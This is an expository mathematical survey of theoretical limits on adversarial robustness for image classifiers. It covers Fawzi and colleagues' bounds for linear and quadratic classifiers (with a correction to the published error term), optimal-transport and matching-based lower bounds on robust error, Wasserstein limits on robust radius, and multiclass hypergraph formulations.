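The quadratic classifiers in the paper compute the score f(x) = xᵀAx, a weighted sum of products of pairs of pixels, where the symmetric matrix A holds the weights. The eigenvalues of A measure how strongly the score rises or falls along a set of perpendicular directions. At least one eigenvalue must be positive and at least one negative, since otherwise the classifier would give every input the same answer. The theorem also requires the largest and smallest eigenvalues to be within a factor of K of each other in absolute value.

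Suppose a point x has a positive score f(x), and let −ν be the most negative eigenvalue. Moving x a distance t along the corresponding eigenvector, away from the origin, lowers the score by at least νt². The boundary is therefore at most √(f(x)/ν) away, so γ = ½.

The distance between the class means now gives way to a difference between second-moment matrices. The second-moment matrix C of a class contains the average of xᵢxⱼ for every pair of pixels i and j, so it records which pixels tend to be bright together. With the error term corrected as explained below, the bound is

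average robustness ≤ 2 √( K ( ‖p₊C₊ − p₋C₋‖* + 2M²δ ) )

The norm ‖·‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

The error term in the published theorem has M where it should have M². In the proof, Fawzi and colleagues bound |xᵀAx| by ‖A‖‖x‖, but the correct inequality is |xᵀAx| ≤ ‖A‖‖x‖². The mistake is in both the preprint and the journal version, and *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a shorter workshop paper, has the same bound. Multiplying every pixel value by 10 makes every distance ten times larger, so the limit should also grow tenfold. The second-moment term grows a hundredfold, or tenfold after the square root. The published error term grows only tenfold, or about 3.2 times after the square root. With M², it would also grow tenfold after the square root.

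The correction doesn't affect the paper's main conclusions. It makes no difference when the classifier has no errors, as in the striped-image example, or when M = 1, as in the experiments with images of unit length. For M below 1, the published bound still holds but is looser than necessary, while for M above 1 it is too small and the proof does not support it.

The leading factor of 2 is 4^(1−γ), so averaging over all the inputs at once removes it. This halves the limit, a far larger change than the correction makes for most of the paper's examples.

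### The striped images

The striped images show how these limits compare with what classifiers achieve. Each image has √d × √d pixels and contains one complete vertical or horizontal line. Fawzi and colleagues add a brightness a to every pixel of a vertical image and subtract it from every pixel of a horizontal one. The earlier example used d = 4 and a = 0.05.

The class means are uniform grey images that differ by 2a in every pixel, so they are 2a√d = 0.2 apart. No error-free linear classifier can have an average robustness above 0.10. The classifier that sums the pixels reaches this limit because its weights are all equal, so its boundary is perpendicular to the line between the class means.

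The quadratic rule is (top left − bottom right) × (bottom left − top right). The two differences have the same sign for a vertical stripe, giving a product of +1, and opposite signs for a horizontal stripe, giving −1. The brightness a cancels out. An image is on the boundary when one of the differences is zero. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary makes two diagonally opposite pixels equal by changing each of them by ½, and its length is √(¼ + ¼) = 0.707.

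The family's limit depends on the nuclear norm of C₊ − C₋, which is 2 + 8a = 2.4. The classes are equally common, so the term in the bound is half of this, 1.2. The eigenvalues of this rule's matrix are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so K = 1 and the limit is 2√1.2 ≈ 2.19. Without the unnecessary factor of 2, the limit is about 1.10.

The distance between individual images also gives a ceiling for all classifiers, which the paper does not compare with these limits. Every vertical image lies √(2 + 16a²) = 1.428 from every horizontal image, and the robust radii of such a pair cannot add up to more than that. No error-free classifier can therefore have an average robust radius above 0.714.

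| Classifier | Average robustness | Published limit for its family | Share of the 0.714 ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the pixels (linear) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 14% |
| Product of diagonal differences (quadratic) | 0.707 | 2.19 | 99% |
| Label of the nearest image | 0.714 | none | 100% |

The linear limit is exact here and fully explains the linear rule's weakness. The quadratic limit is too loose to explain anything, since even its tightened value of 1.10 exceeds the robustness any accurate classifier could achieve. Most of the remaining excess arises because the proof uses a perturbation of length 1 along a single direction, while the shortest perturbation splits the change between two directions.

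The gap between the limit for linear classifiers and the limit for accurate classifiers in general grows with image size. Fawzi and colleagues set a = 0.1/√d, which keeps the linear limit at 0.10 for every image size. The distance between a vertical and a horizontal image is √(2(√d − 1) + 4a²d), which is 9.90 for 50 × 50 images. The general limit is half that distance, 4.95, so the best linear classifier reaches only about a fiftieth of it. Vertical and horizontal lines differ in more pixels as the images grow, but each pixel belongs to a line in only one image in √d, so nearly all of that difference disappears in the class averages.

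Fawzi and colleagues also checked the effect of errors on the ten possible 5 × 5 images by trying every way a linear classifier can divide them. Their bound was exact at zero error, and they judged it reasonably close elsewhere. Allowing one error in the ten images raises the bound from 0.10 to about 1.0.

### Random noise against a flat boundary

A small distance between the class means does not make a linear classifier sensitive to random noise. Let q be the share of perturbations that the random-noise radius allows to change the answer, which was 1% in the digit experiment. If a point is at distance D from a flat boundary, a random perturbation of length t crosses the boundary with a probability of at most 2 exp(−D²d / 2t²). Setting this equal to q and solving for t gives a length that is certainly tolerable. A similar lower bound on the probability gives a length that is certainly too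 great. Averaged over the data, the result for any q below 1/12 is

√d / √(2 ln(2/q)) ≤ random-noise radius / average robustness ≤ √d / √(1 − 12q)

With q = 1%, the ratio lies between 0.31√d and 1.07√d. For 50 × 50 striped images, d = 2,500 and √d = 50, so the linear classifier tolerates at least 15 times as much random noise as worst-case perturbation. A sharper upper bound limits the ratio to 34. The normal approximation used earlier gives 50/2.33 = 21.5, which is within this range. A classifier that an attacker can defeat with a perturbation of length 0.10 therefore withstands nearly all random perturbations of length 1.5.

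The extension to curved boundaries in the 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues depends on a strict condition. For each point on the boundary, they consider the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits entirely on one side. They measure curvature by the smallest of these balls over all points and both sides. If an attacker searches a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the theorem requires this ball's radius to be at least 500 times the robust radius. For purely random noise, the condition is even stricter. Their estimates nevertheless closely matched measurements on trained networks. Either the boundaries of those networks are very flat near the data, or the result holds under weaker conditions than those used in the proof.

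*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyzes a model with two classes whose means lie on opposite sides of the origin. The best linear classifier against worst-case perturbations of size e is the best ordinary classifier for a harder task, in which each mean has moved a distance e toward the origin, bringing the classes closer together. If the classifier may fail on a fixed share of random perturbations, however small that share is, the means still move, but the resulting loss of accuracy vanishes as the dimension grows, unlike the loss from worst-case perturbations.

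### Where the means mislead

Classes with equal means can still be easy to separate. Suppose one class lies on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a circle of radius 2 around the same centre. Both means are at the centre, so every linear classifier makes errors. But the circles are 1 apart, and a classifier whose boundary is the circle of radius 1.5 around that centre has a robust radius of 0.5 at every point, which is the best possible.

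The circles also show a weakness of the quadratic measure. No classifier of the form xᵀAx can tell them apart, because doubling x multiplies the score by four and leaves its sign unchanged. Each point on the inner circle is therefore assigned to the same class as the point directly outside it. Yet the circles' second-moment matrices differ by 1.5 in each of the two diagonal entries, and the resulting nuclear norm of 3 suggests that a robust quadratic classifier could exist. A circular boundary requires a constant term, which the classifiers in the theorem don't have.

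Two different classes can also have a second-moment distance of zero. For example, one class on a line might take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, while the other takes the value 0 with probability 3/4 and the values −2 and 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both classes have mean 0 and second moment 1, but points from different classes are always at least 1 apart, and a fourth-degree polynomial separates the classes with a robust radius of at least 0.5 at every point.

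A large distance between the means does not guarantee robustness either, because the theorem gives only an upper limit. Suppose inputs have two features. The first is usually 5 in the positive class and −5 in the negative class, but it has the opposite sign in 10% of each class. The second is always 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class. The means are 8 apart, so the theorem's limit on average robustness is 4. But a classifier without errors has to separate points that are only 0.2 apart, and its average robustness cannot exceed 0.18. The linear limit is therefore 22 times too high. A classifier that used only the first feature would be much more robust but wrong 10% of the time.

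Averaging also hides how robustness varies across points. An average of 0.10 could mean that every point has a robust radius of 0.10, or that half the points are on the boundary and the rest are 0.20 away. The average still limits the share of points with a robust radius of at least e, which by Markov's inequality is at most the average divided by e. For an error-free linear classifier and equally common classes, robust accuracy at budget e is therefore at most ‖m₊ − m₋‖/(2e). If the class means are 0.2 apart, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 is at most 50%. On the striped images it is zero at that budget, because every image is exactly 0.10 from the boundary.

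*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) uses error rates that take the true label into account. One, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that a linear classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to its boundary for an attack to succeed. Average robustness increases when misclassified inputs lie farther from the boundary, but the boundary error does not change.

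### Several classes

The original theorems cover two classes. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, give a related definition of robustness for any number of classes. They assume that each class follows a normal distribution, with a different mean but the same covariance, and they rescale the inputs so that every class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Distances between means are then Mahalanobis distances. For each pair of classes, they compute the average distance from a point of one class to the boundary between the two. They define the classifier's robustness as the smallest of these averages.

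If two equally common classes have means D apart, the distance from a random point to the boundary halfway between them is |D/2 + z|, where z is a standard normal variable. Its average is

√(2/π) exp(−D²/8) + ½D [1 − 2Φ(−D/2)]

where Φ(−D/2) is the classifier's error rate. For large D this is almost exactly D/2, as in the linear limit. At D = 4, where the error rate is 2.3%, the average is 2.02 instead of 2. At D = 2 and an error rate of 16%, it is 1.17 instead of 1.

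As D approaches zero, the average distance to the boundary approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, rather than zero. When D is zero, the classes are identical and the classifier is guessing, yet its measured robustness is still substantial. This happens because the formula does not use labels and counts distance from the boundary as positive on either side. If points on the wrong side counted as negative, the average would be exactly D/2 for every D.

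Pang and colleagues then ask how to arrange the means so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. They fix the length of the longest mean vector at √C and show that half the smallest distance is at most √(LC / (2(L − 1))) for L classes. The optimal arrangement places the means at the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. The limit is √C for two classes and 0.745√C for ten, and it never falls below 0.707√C, so adding classes beyond two lowers it by less than 30%.

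The definition overstates the robust radius when there are many classes. It uses the smallest of the average distances to each boundary, but an attacker can choose the nearest boundary separately for each point, which gives a smaller average. With the paper's settings of L = 10 and C = 100, the limit is 7.45, but the mean distance from a point to the nearest of the nine boundaries is about 6.4.

Images in pixel space do not follow normal distributions of this kind, so Pang and colleagues trained a network to transform them into features that do, then classified those features. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slow but powerful search for the smallest successful perturbation, needed an average distortion of 2.80 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) to fool this network, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary one. The error rate on unperturbed images rose from 7.1% to 8.0%.

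Their results with weaker attacks look far better but are less credible. The network kept 89.7% accuracy when an iterative attack could change every pixel by up to 20% of its range. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on nearly every image with a typical change of about 1% of the range, so the weaker attack probably missed perturbations that exist. The theory also applies only to distances between features. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the robustness of a linear classifier on learned features can differ greatly from that of the whole system, because a small change in the pixels may move the features a long way.

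### Does flexibility bring robustness?

Fawzi and colleagues conclude that adversarial instability comes from the "low flexibility" of classifiers relative to the difficulty of the task. This contradicts the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that the high nonlinearity of neural networks causes it. The striped images support Fawzi and colleagues' argument, since linear rules can detect only the images' brightness, while a quadratic rule can detect the direction of the stripe.

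For other tasks, the argument is a comparison of two upper limits, and a higher limit does not imply a more robust classifier. The preprint takes the larger quadratic measure as a sign that adversarial examples are harder to find for more flexible classifiers. The journal version is more careful. It claims only that robust classifiers may exist in flexible families, and adds that a particular quadratic classifier can be less robust than a linear one.

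On photographs of airplanes and automobiles, the quadratic SVM had an average robustness of 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the linear SVM, although the second-moment term alone would allow up to 0.87. The most flexible SVM reached only 0.06. On handwritten digits, however, the more flexible classifiers were clearly more robust.

Results for neural networks were also mixed. Fawzi and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three layers on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, stopping early where necessary so that each had an error of about 35%. Average robustness rose considerably from one layer to two, but only slightly from two to three. Widening a one-layer network from about 10 to 100 feature maps also adds flexibility, but it made almost no difference to robustness. Two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, were about equally fragile on ImageNet, where a perturbation with 0.3% of the image's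 norm was enough to change the predicted class.

More recent theory supports the weaker claim that flexible families contain robust classifiers with little loss of accuracy. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the best classifier under attack with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, without restricting the shape of the boundary. The paper proves that the Hausdorff distance between the two, the farthest that any point of one set lies from the other, is at most of order √e, or e if the Bayes classifier is regular enough. It contrasts this with earlier results for simple families, in which robustness and accuracy can be incompatible. A small distance between class means therefore rules out robust linear classifiers but not robust classifiers with curved boundaries.

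## Overlap of class distributions under attack

Neither of the limits described so far is exact for all classifiers. The smallest distance between classes does not reflect how often close pairs occur, and the distance between class means limits only linear classifiers. An exact limit has to account for all the inputs that an attacker can make identical to inputs of another class. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves a theorem that gives such a limit for two equally common classes. The limit is the optimal robust error, the lowest error that any classifier could reach against perturbations within the budget e. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof of nearly the same theorem.

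### Indistinguishable inputs

Two inputs from different classes are adversarially indistinguishable if the perturbation balls of radius e around them share a point. An attacker can move either input to that point, where the classifier gives the same answer for both, so it misclassifies at least one of the two.

For images with continuous pixel values, the balls meet exactly when the inputs are at most 2e apart. This test can fail for bit strings, because two strings that differ in one bit have no string between them, but the definition still applies. In the parity problem with a budget of one flip, each string is indistinguishable from the string that differs from it only in the first bit. This pairs off all the strings, so every classifier has a robust error of at least one half, which a constant classifier achieves.

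The number of indistinguishable pairs can overstate the number of errors, because pairs can share inputs. If one dog image is within 2e of fifty cat images, there are fifty such pairs, but a classifier can misclassify only the dog image and classify all the cat images correctly. The relevant number is the size of the largest set of pairs in which no input appears twice. Graph theorists call such a set a matching.

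### Proof for a finite dataset

If each class has n equally likely inputs and the largest matching among the indistinguishable pairs has size m, the optimal robust error is m/(2n).

1. *Every classifier makes at least m errors.* It gets at least one input wrong in each pair of the matching, and the pairs have no inputs in common.
2. *Some set of m inputs contains a member of every indistinguishable pair.* This is König's theorem, which holds for any graph whose edges all run between two groups.
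3. *A classifier can get all the other inputs right.* Without those m inputs, no indistinguishable pairs remain, so the balls around the remaining inputs of one class do not meet those of the other. The classifier can give every point in a ball the label of the input at its centre, and it can answer anything elsewhere.

The second step needs a proof because the matching contains 2m inputs, and accepting errors on all of them would double the error. Let A and B be the two classes, and consider the paths that start at the A inputs left out of the matching. Each path goes from an A input to any B input indistinguishable from it, and from a B input to its partner in the matching. Let S be the set of all B inputs that lie on these paths and all A inputs that do not.

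The steps never reach an unmatched B input, because if they did, swapping the pairs along the path would produce a larger matching. From the B member of a matched pair, the steps go on to its A partner, which they can reach no other way. The set therefore contains exactly one member of each matched pair and no other inputs, for a total of m. It also contains a member of every indistinguishable pair. If the steps reach the pair's A member, they also reach its B member, which is in the set. Otherwise, the A member is in the set.

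Optimal transport is the problem of pairing off two distributions at the lowest average cost. Let a pair cost 0 if its members are indistinguishable and 1 if they are not. The cheapest way to pair every A input with a B input uses as many free pairs as possible, so it has m free pairs and n − m pairs that cost 1. (Splitting an input's probability among several partners cannot lower the cost.) The average cost is 1 − m/n, which gives

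optimal transport cost = 1 − 2 × optimal robust error

Bhagoji and colleagues prove this equation for general distributions and a wide range of attacks, and note that the finite case is essentially König's theorem. For a restricted family of classifiers, such as linear ones or networks of a given size, the equation still gives a lower bound on the robust error.

With a budget of zero, only identical inputs are indistinguishable. The transport cost is then the total variation distance, a standard measure of how well an observer could tell from one draw which of two distributions it came from. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

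A small example on a line shows how the error grows with the budget. Class A has inputs at 0, 1 and 5, and class B has inputs at 1.5, 3 and 9, all equally likely.

| Budget e | Indistinguishable pairs | Largest matching | Transport cost | Optimal robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3/6 |

At e = 0.5, the only indistinguishable pair is 1 and 1.5. At e = 1 there are four such pairs, but each includes 1.5 or 3, so a matching can contain at most two of them. A classifier that outputs A below 7 and B above it is not robust at 1.5 and 3, but it classifies the other four inputs correctly under every perturbation.

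The second error becomes unavoidable at a budget of 1, when the balls around 3 and 5 touch at 4 and the balls around 1 and 3 touch at 2. With a budget of 0.99, neither pair would be indistinguishable and the optimal robust error would still be 1/6. This error rises in steps at budgets of 0.25, 1 and 2, the first of which is r, half the smallest distance between the classes.

### Overlap after the attack

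The argument for general distributions replaces König's theorem with a result that Pydi and Jog attribute to Strassen. For any closed set S of inputs, let S′ contain every point within 2e of S. The transport cost is the largest value, over all choices of S, of

P₊(S) − P₋(S′)

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities under the positive and the negative class. A positive input in S can form a free pair only with a negative input in S′. If the positive class has more probability in S than the negative class has in S′, the excess has to pay.

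The set S also defines a classifier that labels an input positive if it is within e of S and negative otherwise. This classifier correctly labels positive inputs in S and negative inputs outside S′ under any perturbation within the budget. Its robust accuracy is therefore at least ½[P₊(S) + 1 − P₋(S′)], and for the best S this bound equals one minus the optimal robust error. In the example on the line, with e = 1 and B as the positive class, the best S contains only the input at 9. The cost is 1/3 − 0 = 1/3, as in the table.

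*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) presents a minimax theorem from earlier work that describes the problem from the attacker's side. Suppose the attacker must commit to a way of moving the inputs, each by at most e, before anyone chooses the classifier. The classifier's designer then knows the two altered distributions and faces an ordinary classification problem. The theorem establishes that the attacker loses nothing by going first, so the optimal robust error equals the largest ordinary error that the attacker can make unavoidable by moving the two distributions so that they overlap. On the line with e = 1, the attacker can move 0 and 1.5 to the same point, and 3 and 5 to 4, which forces two errors in six.

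If the attacker can make the two distributions identical, no classifier does better than guessing, and the optimal robust error is one half. Pydi and Jog prove that this happens exactly when the attacker's budget e is at least half the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the classes. This distance is the longest distance within any pair when the two distributions are paired off to make that longest distance as short as possible. On the line, the best pairing is 0 with 1.5, 1 with 3, and 5 with 9, so the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 4 and the error reaches one half at e = 2. The error starts to rise from zero when the budget reaches half the shortest distance between the classes.

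An attacker who must respect the budget only on average over the inputs is more powerful than the ordinary attacker, who must respect it on every input, because small changes to some inputs leave room for large changes to others. Pydi and Jog illustrate this with a budget of 3/4, one class that is uniform between 0 and 1, and another that always takes the value 0. They give the optimal robust error against the ordinary attacker as 3/8, but by their theorem it is 1/2, because no two inputs are more than 1 apart, which is less than twice the budget. The figure of 3/8 would be right if the attacker could perturb only the uniform class.

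With a budget of 0.25, the ordinary attacker can merge the inputs at 0 only with inputs up to 0.5, which forces an error of 25%. An attacker with an average budget of 0.25 can turn both classes into a uniform distribution between 0 and 0.5. This moves the inputs of each class by 0.25 on average and forces an error of 50%.

The equation relating transport cost to error assumes that the classes are equally common. For classes of unequal size, *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) uses optimal partial transport, which can leave some probability unmatched. The matching proof applies unchanged in the finite case, where the optimal robust error is m divided by the total number of inputs.

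### Two normal distributions

Let the two classes follow one-dimensional normal distributions with variance 1, the positive class with mean +2 and the negative class with mean −2. An attacker can move every positive input down by e and every negative input up by e, which gives normal distributions with means 2 − e and −(2 − e). For e up to 2, the lowest ordinary error on the shifted distributions is Q(2 − e), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. No classifier can therefore have a robust error below Q(2 − e).

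The classifier that outputs the sign of the input reaches that limit. It fails on an input from the positive class if the input is below e, which has probability Q(2 − e), and its error on the negative class is the same by symmetry. The optimal robust error is therefore 2.3% at e = 0, 15.9% at e = 1 and 50% at e = 2. Beyond e = 2 the optimal error stays at 50%, but the sign classifier does worse. Its robust error is 84% at e = 3, so a constant classifier beats it, as Pydi and Jog point out.

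Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case of normal distributions with any shared covariance, in any number of dimensions and for attacks in any norm. A linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers, including those with curved boundaries. If the data vary equally in all directions and the attacker's norm is l2, the same linear classifier is optimal at every attack budget for which the error is below one half.

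Under l-infinity attacks, the best classifier usually depends on the attacker's budget e. The attacker can shift every feature by e at once, which removes the difference between the class means in any feature where they are within e of zero. Suppose one feature has class means of ±2 and sixteen others have class means of ±0.5, all independent with variance 1.

| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error at e = 0.5 |
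| --- | --- | --- |
| Best for clean data (uses all 17 features) | 0.2% | 14.4% |
| Best at e = 0.5 (uses only the strong feature) | 2.3% | 6.7% |

This is another conflict between accuracy and robustness, like the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between the attacker's norm and the shape of the data. An l-infinity constraint limits only the largest change to any feature, so an attacker can change seventeen features by as much as one.

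Pydi and Jog also solve the case of two normal distributions on a line with different variances. Suppose both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 3 for the wide class and 1 for the narrow class. The best classifier assigns an input to the wide class if it lies outside the interval from −m to m. For clean data, m is 1.57 and the error is 25.8%. At a budget of 0.5, m grows to 2.24 and the optimal robust error is 36.0%, compared with 39.7% if the boundary stayed at ±1.57. The two classes are equally dense at ±1.57, but narrow-class inputs are more common just inside that boundary than wide-class inputs are just outside it. An attacker would therefore gain more at that boundary by pushing narrow-class inputs out than by pulling wide-class inputs in, and moving the boundary outward reduces that gain.

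### Calculating the error from samples

The matching argument is also a practical algorithm. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. For MNIST the classes were the digits 3 and 7. They computed the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other, marked the pairs that were more than 2e apart as costing 1, and used a standard matching routine to find the cheapest pairing. In the l-infinity norm the classes were so far apart that the limits were of little interest. They therefore concentrated on the l2 norm, where the error rises from zero toward one half as the budget grows. (A later section compares these limits with trained networks.)

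The error approached one half on CIFAR-10 only at a much larger l2 budget than on the other two datasets, and Bhagoji and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated. Part of the difference arises because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an MNIST image has 784, so the same typical difference in each value produces about twice the l2 distance.

The size of the largest matching is much less sensitive to bad data than a minimum is. Changing one image or its label alters that size by at most one. With 4,000 images, this changes the optimal robust error by at most 0.025 percentage points.

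The calculation is exact for the sample but tends to underestimate the optimal robust error of the underlying distribution. The classifier that is best for the whole distribution has an average robust error over random samples equal to the distribution's optimal robust error. The best classifier for each sample does at least as well on that sample, and usually better. The sample's optimal robust error is therefore, on average, a lower bound for the distribution's, but the bound can be very loose. In the normal example, a sample almost never contains two identical inputs with different labels, so at e = 0 its optimal error is almost always zero, while the true value is 2.3%.

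The problem gets worse in high dimensions, where sampled points lie far apart. The section on the smallest distance uses a sample of 60,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. This sample has no indistinguishable pairs at the attack's budget, so the algorithm would return an optimal robust error of zero. A value of zero from a sample is therefore weak evidence that robust classification is possible, though a high value is good evidence that it is difficult.

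### The mean robust radius and Wasserstein distance

The optimal robust error is defined for a given attack budget. A second connection with optimal transport limits the mean robust radius, which does not depend on a budget. This connection uses the signed distance s(x) from an input x to the decision boundary, which is positive where the classifier predicts the positive class and negative where it predicts the negative class.

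The signed distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a classical fact that *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves directly. For two inputs on the same side of the boundary, it follows from the triangle inequality. For two inputs on opposite sides, it follows from the earlier argument that their robust radii add up to at most the distance between them. In both cases

s(x) − s(x′) ≤ ‖x − x′‖

Define the signed robust radius of an input as its distance to the boundary, counted as positive if the classifier gets the input right and negative if it does not. For equally common classes, the mean signed robust radius is half the mean of s over the positive class minus half its mean over the negative class. Now pair off the positive inputs with the negative ones in any way and average the inequality over the pairs. The left side becomes twice the mean signed robust radius, and the right side becomes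 the mean distance within pairs. The inequality holds for every pairing, so it holds for the one with the smallest mean distance. That smallest mean is the 1-Wasserstein distance W₁, the optimal transport cost when the price of a pair is simply the distance between its members. Therefore

mean signed robust radius ≤ ½ W₁

This bound applies to all classifiers. It has the same form as the limit for linear classifiers, but with W₁ in place of the distance between the class means. W₁ is always at least as large as that distance. For the striped 2 × 2 images, half of W₁ is 0.714, which is exactly the average robustness of the nearest-image classifier.

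The normal example also reaches the bound. Shifting the negative class by 4 turns it into the positive class. Since the means are 4 apart, no pairing can have a smaller mean distance, so W₁ is 4 and half of it is 2. For the sign rule, s(x) = x, and the mean signed robust radius is ½(2 − (−2)) = 2. The average robustness is slightly higher, at 2.02, because it does not depend on the labels. The two averages are equal for classifiers without errors.

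*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) contains a closely related result for classifiers whose score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The absolute value of such a score at x is a certificate, because no smaller perturbation can change the classifier's answer. The paper uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem, by which W₁ equals the largest possible difference between a function's averages over the two classes, given that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The score that achieves this difference has the highest mean certificate, with the certificates of misclassified points counted as negative. Since the signed distance to any boundary also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the same duality gives the bound on robust radii. It also underlies Wasserstein GANs, which are networks trained to generate realistic data (*Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 survey).

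*On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) relates W₁ to the margin of a classifier with a bounded Lipschitz constant. If a score is at least 1 on the positive class and at most −1 on the negative class, its class averages differ by at least 2, so by the same inequality its Lipschitz constant must be at least 2/W₁. This lower bound decreases as the classes move farther apart, which allows the score to change more gradually.

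A classifier can have a high mean signed robust radius and still be inaccurate. Suppose the negative class has inputs at 0 and 10 and the positive class has inputs at 1 and 11. The pairing with the smallest mean distance has a mean distance of 1, so the mean signed radius can be at most 0.5. A classifier with boundaries at 0.5, 5.5 and 10.5 reaches this limit by classifying every input correctly with a robust radius of 0.5. A classifier that answers "positive" above 5 also reaches it, although it gets the inputs at 1 and 10 wrong and so is right only half the time. Its signed radii at 0, 1, 10 and 11 are 5, −4, −5 and 6, which also average 0.5.

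Overlap can also arise in training. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) observes that a classifier trained only to maximise the Wasserstein objective can give overlapping scores to two classes that are easy to separate. The paper adds a hinge loss, as used in support vector machines, to penalise scores that are wrong or too close to zero. *Pay attention to your loss* likewise presents Wasserstein classifiers as having higher robustness certificates but lower accuracy.

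The normal example shows that these measures can differ greatly for the same pair of classes. Multiplying every input by 10 changes the means to ±20 and the standard deviations to 10, which makes the measures differ even more.

| Measure | Means ±2, standard deviation 1 | All inputs multiplied by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest distance between supports | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.954 | 0.954 |
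| Half the 1-Wasserstein distance | 2 | 20 |
| Optimal robust error at e = 1 | 15.9% | 2.9% |

When two classes are normally distributed on a line, the smallest distance between them is zero because each distribution covers the whole line, even if the classes barely overlap. Total variation measures this overlap, but it has no unit of length, so it does not change when all the distances grow tenfold. The Wasserstein distance has a unit of length, but it is an average and does not determine how many inputs an attacker with a given budget can affect.

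It does give a lower bound on that number. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs more than 2e apart is at most their mean distance divided by 2e, and Pydi and Jog deduce that

optimal robust error ≥ ½ (1 − W₁ / 2e)

In the normal example with e = 2, the right-hand side is zero, while the true error is 50%. At e = 4, the right-hand side is 25%, which is half the true error. Pydi and Jog give sharper versions that use higher powers of the distance, but they consider such bounds to be often too loose for practical use.

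### More than two classes

With three or more classes, knowing which pairs of inputs are indistinguishable under attack is not enough to determine how the classes overlap. Consider three equally likely inputs of different classes at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, where an attacker can move each input anywhere within an l2 ball of radius e. At e = 1.1, any two of the balls overlap, but no point lies in all three, because the centre of the triangle is 1.155 from each corner. At e = 1.2, all three balls contain the centre, although the indistinguishable pairs are the same as at e = 1.1.

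The difference matters if the classifier can answer at random, with probabilities that vary across the input space. At e = 1.1, it can choose each of the two classes with probability 1/2 wherever two balls overlap. Each input then has at least an even chance of a correct answer under any perturbation, so the robust error is 1/2. At e = 1.2, the attacker can move all three inputs to the centre, where the probabilities of the three classes add up to at most 1, so the error is 2/3. A deterministic classifier gets at most one of the three inputs right at either value of e.

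Randomizing the classifier doesn't help with two classes because, as Kim and Kwon note, there is always an optimal classifier that gives a definite answer at every point. In the finite case this is König's theorem again, which can fail for graphs that contain triangles.

In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) therefore replace the graph of pairs with a conflict hypergraph, whose edges can join more than two inputs. An edge joins inputs of different classes if their balls share a point, and the probabilities of classifying each input on an edge correctly can add up to at most 1. The optimal robust error is the lowest average error that satisfies all these constraints.

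The number of possible edges makes the optimal error hard to compute. With ten classes of 1,000 images each, there are 45 million pairs of images from different classes and 120 billion triples, and an edge can join up to ten images. Dai and colleagues find that the full problem takes too much computation to solve in practice, so they solve variants that bound the optimal error from both sides.

A common shortcut is to include only the edges that join a few inputs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) explains that this still gives a valid lower bound, because dropping constraints can only make the classifier's task easier. But the bound may be loose. For the triangle at e = 1.2, using only pairs gives 1/2 instead of 2/3.

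García Trillos and García Trillos also extend the theory from errors to other losses, the penalties a classifier is trained to reduce. The most common loss for neural networks is cross-entropy, which is −log p when the classifier gives probability p to the correct class. Cross-entropy is never less than the chance of error, 1 − p, so a lower bound on the error is also a weak lower bound on cross-entropy. For the triangle at e = 1.2, the error bound is 0.67, while the lowest possible cross-entropy is log 3, or 1.10. In their experiments, calculating bounds directly for cross-entropy also gives tighter results.

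The best classifier also depends on the loss. In the earlier example on the line with e = 1, the classifier with the fewest errors gives the correct answers for the inputs at 1.5 and 3 probability zero, so its cross-entropy is infinite. The best classifier for cross-entropy gives the correct answer a probability of 40% for those two inputs and 60% for the three class A inputs, which raises the robust error from 33% to 40%. García Trillos and García Trillos connect such compromises with fair packing, a family of problems about sharing a limited resource without leaving anyone with nothing.

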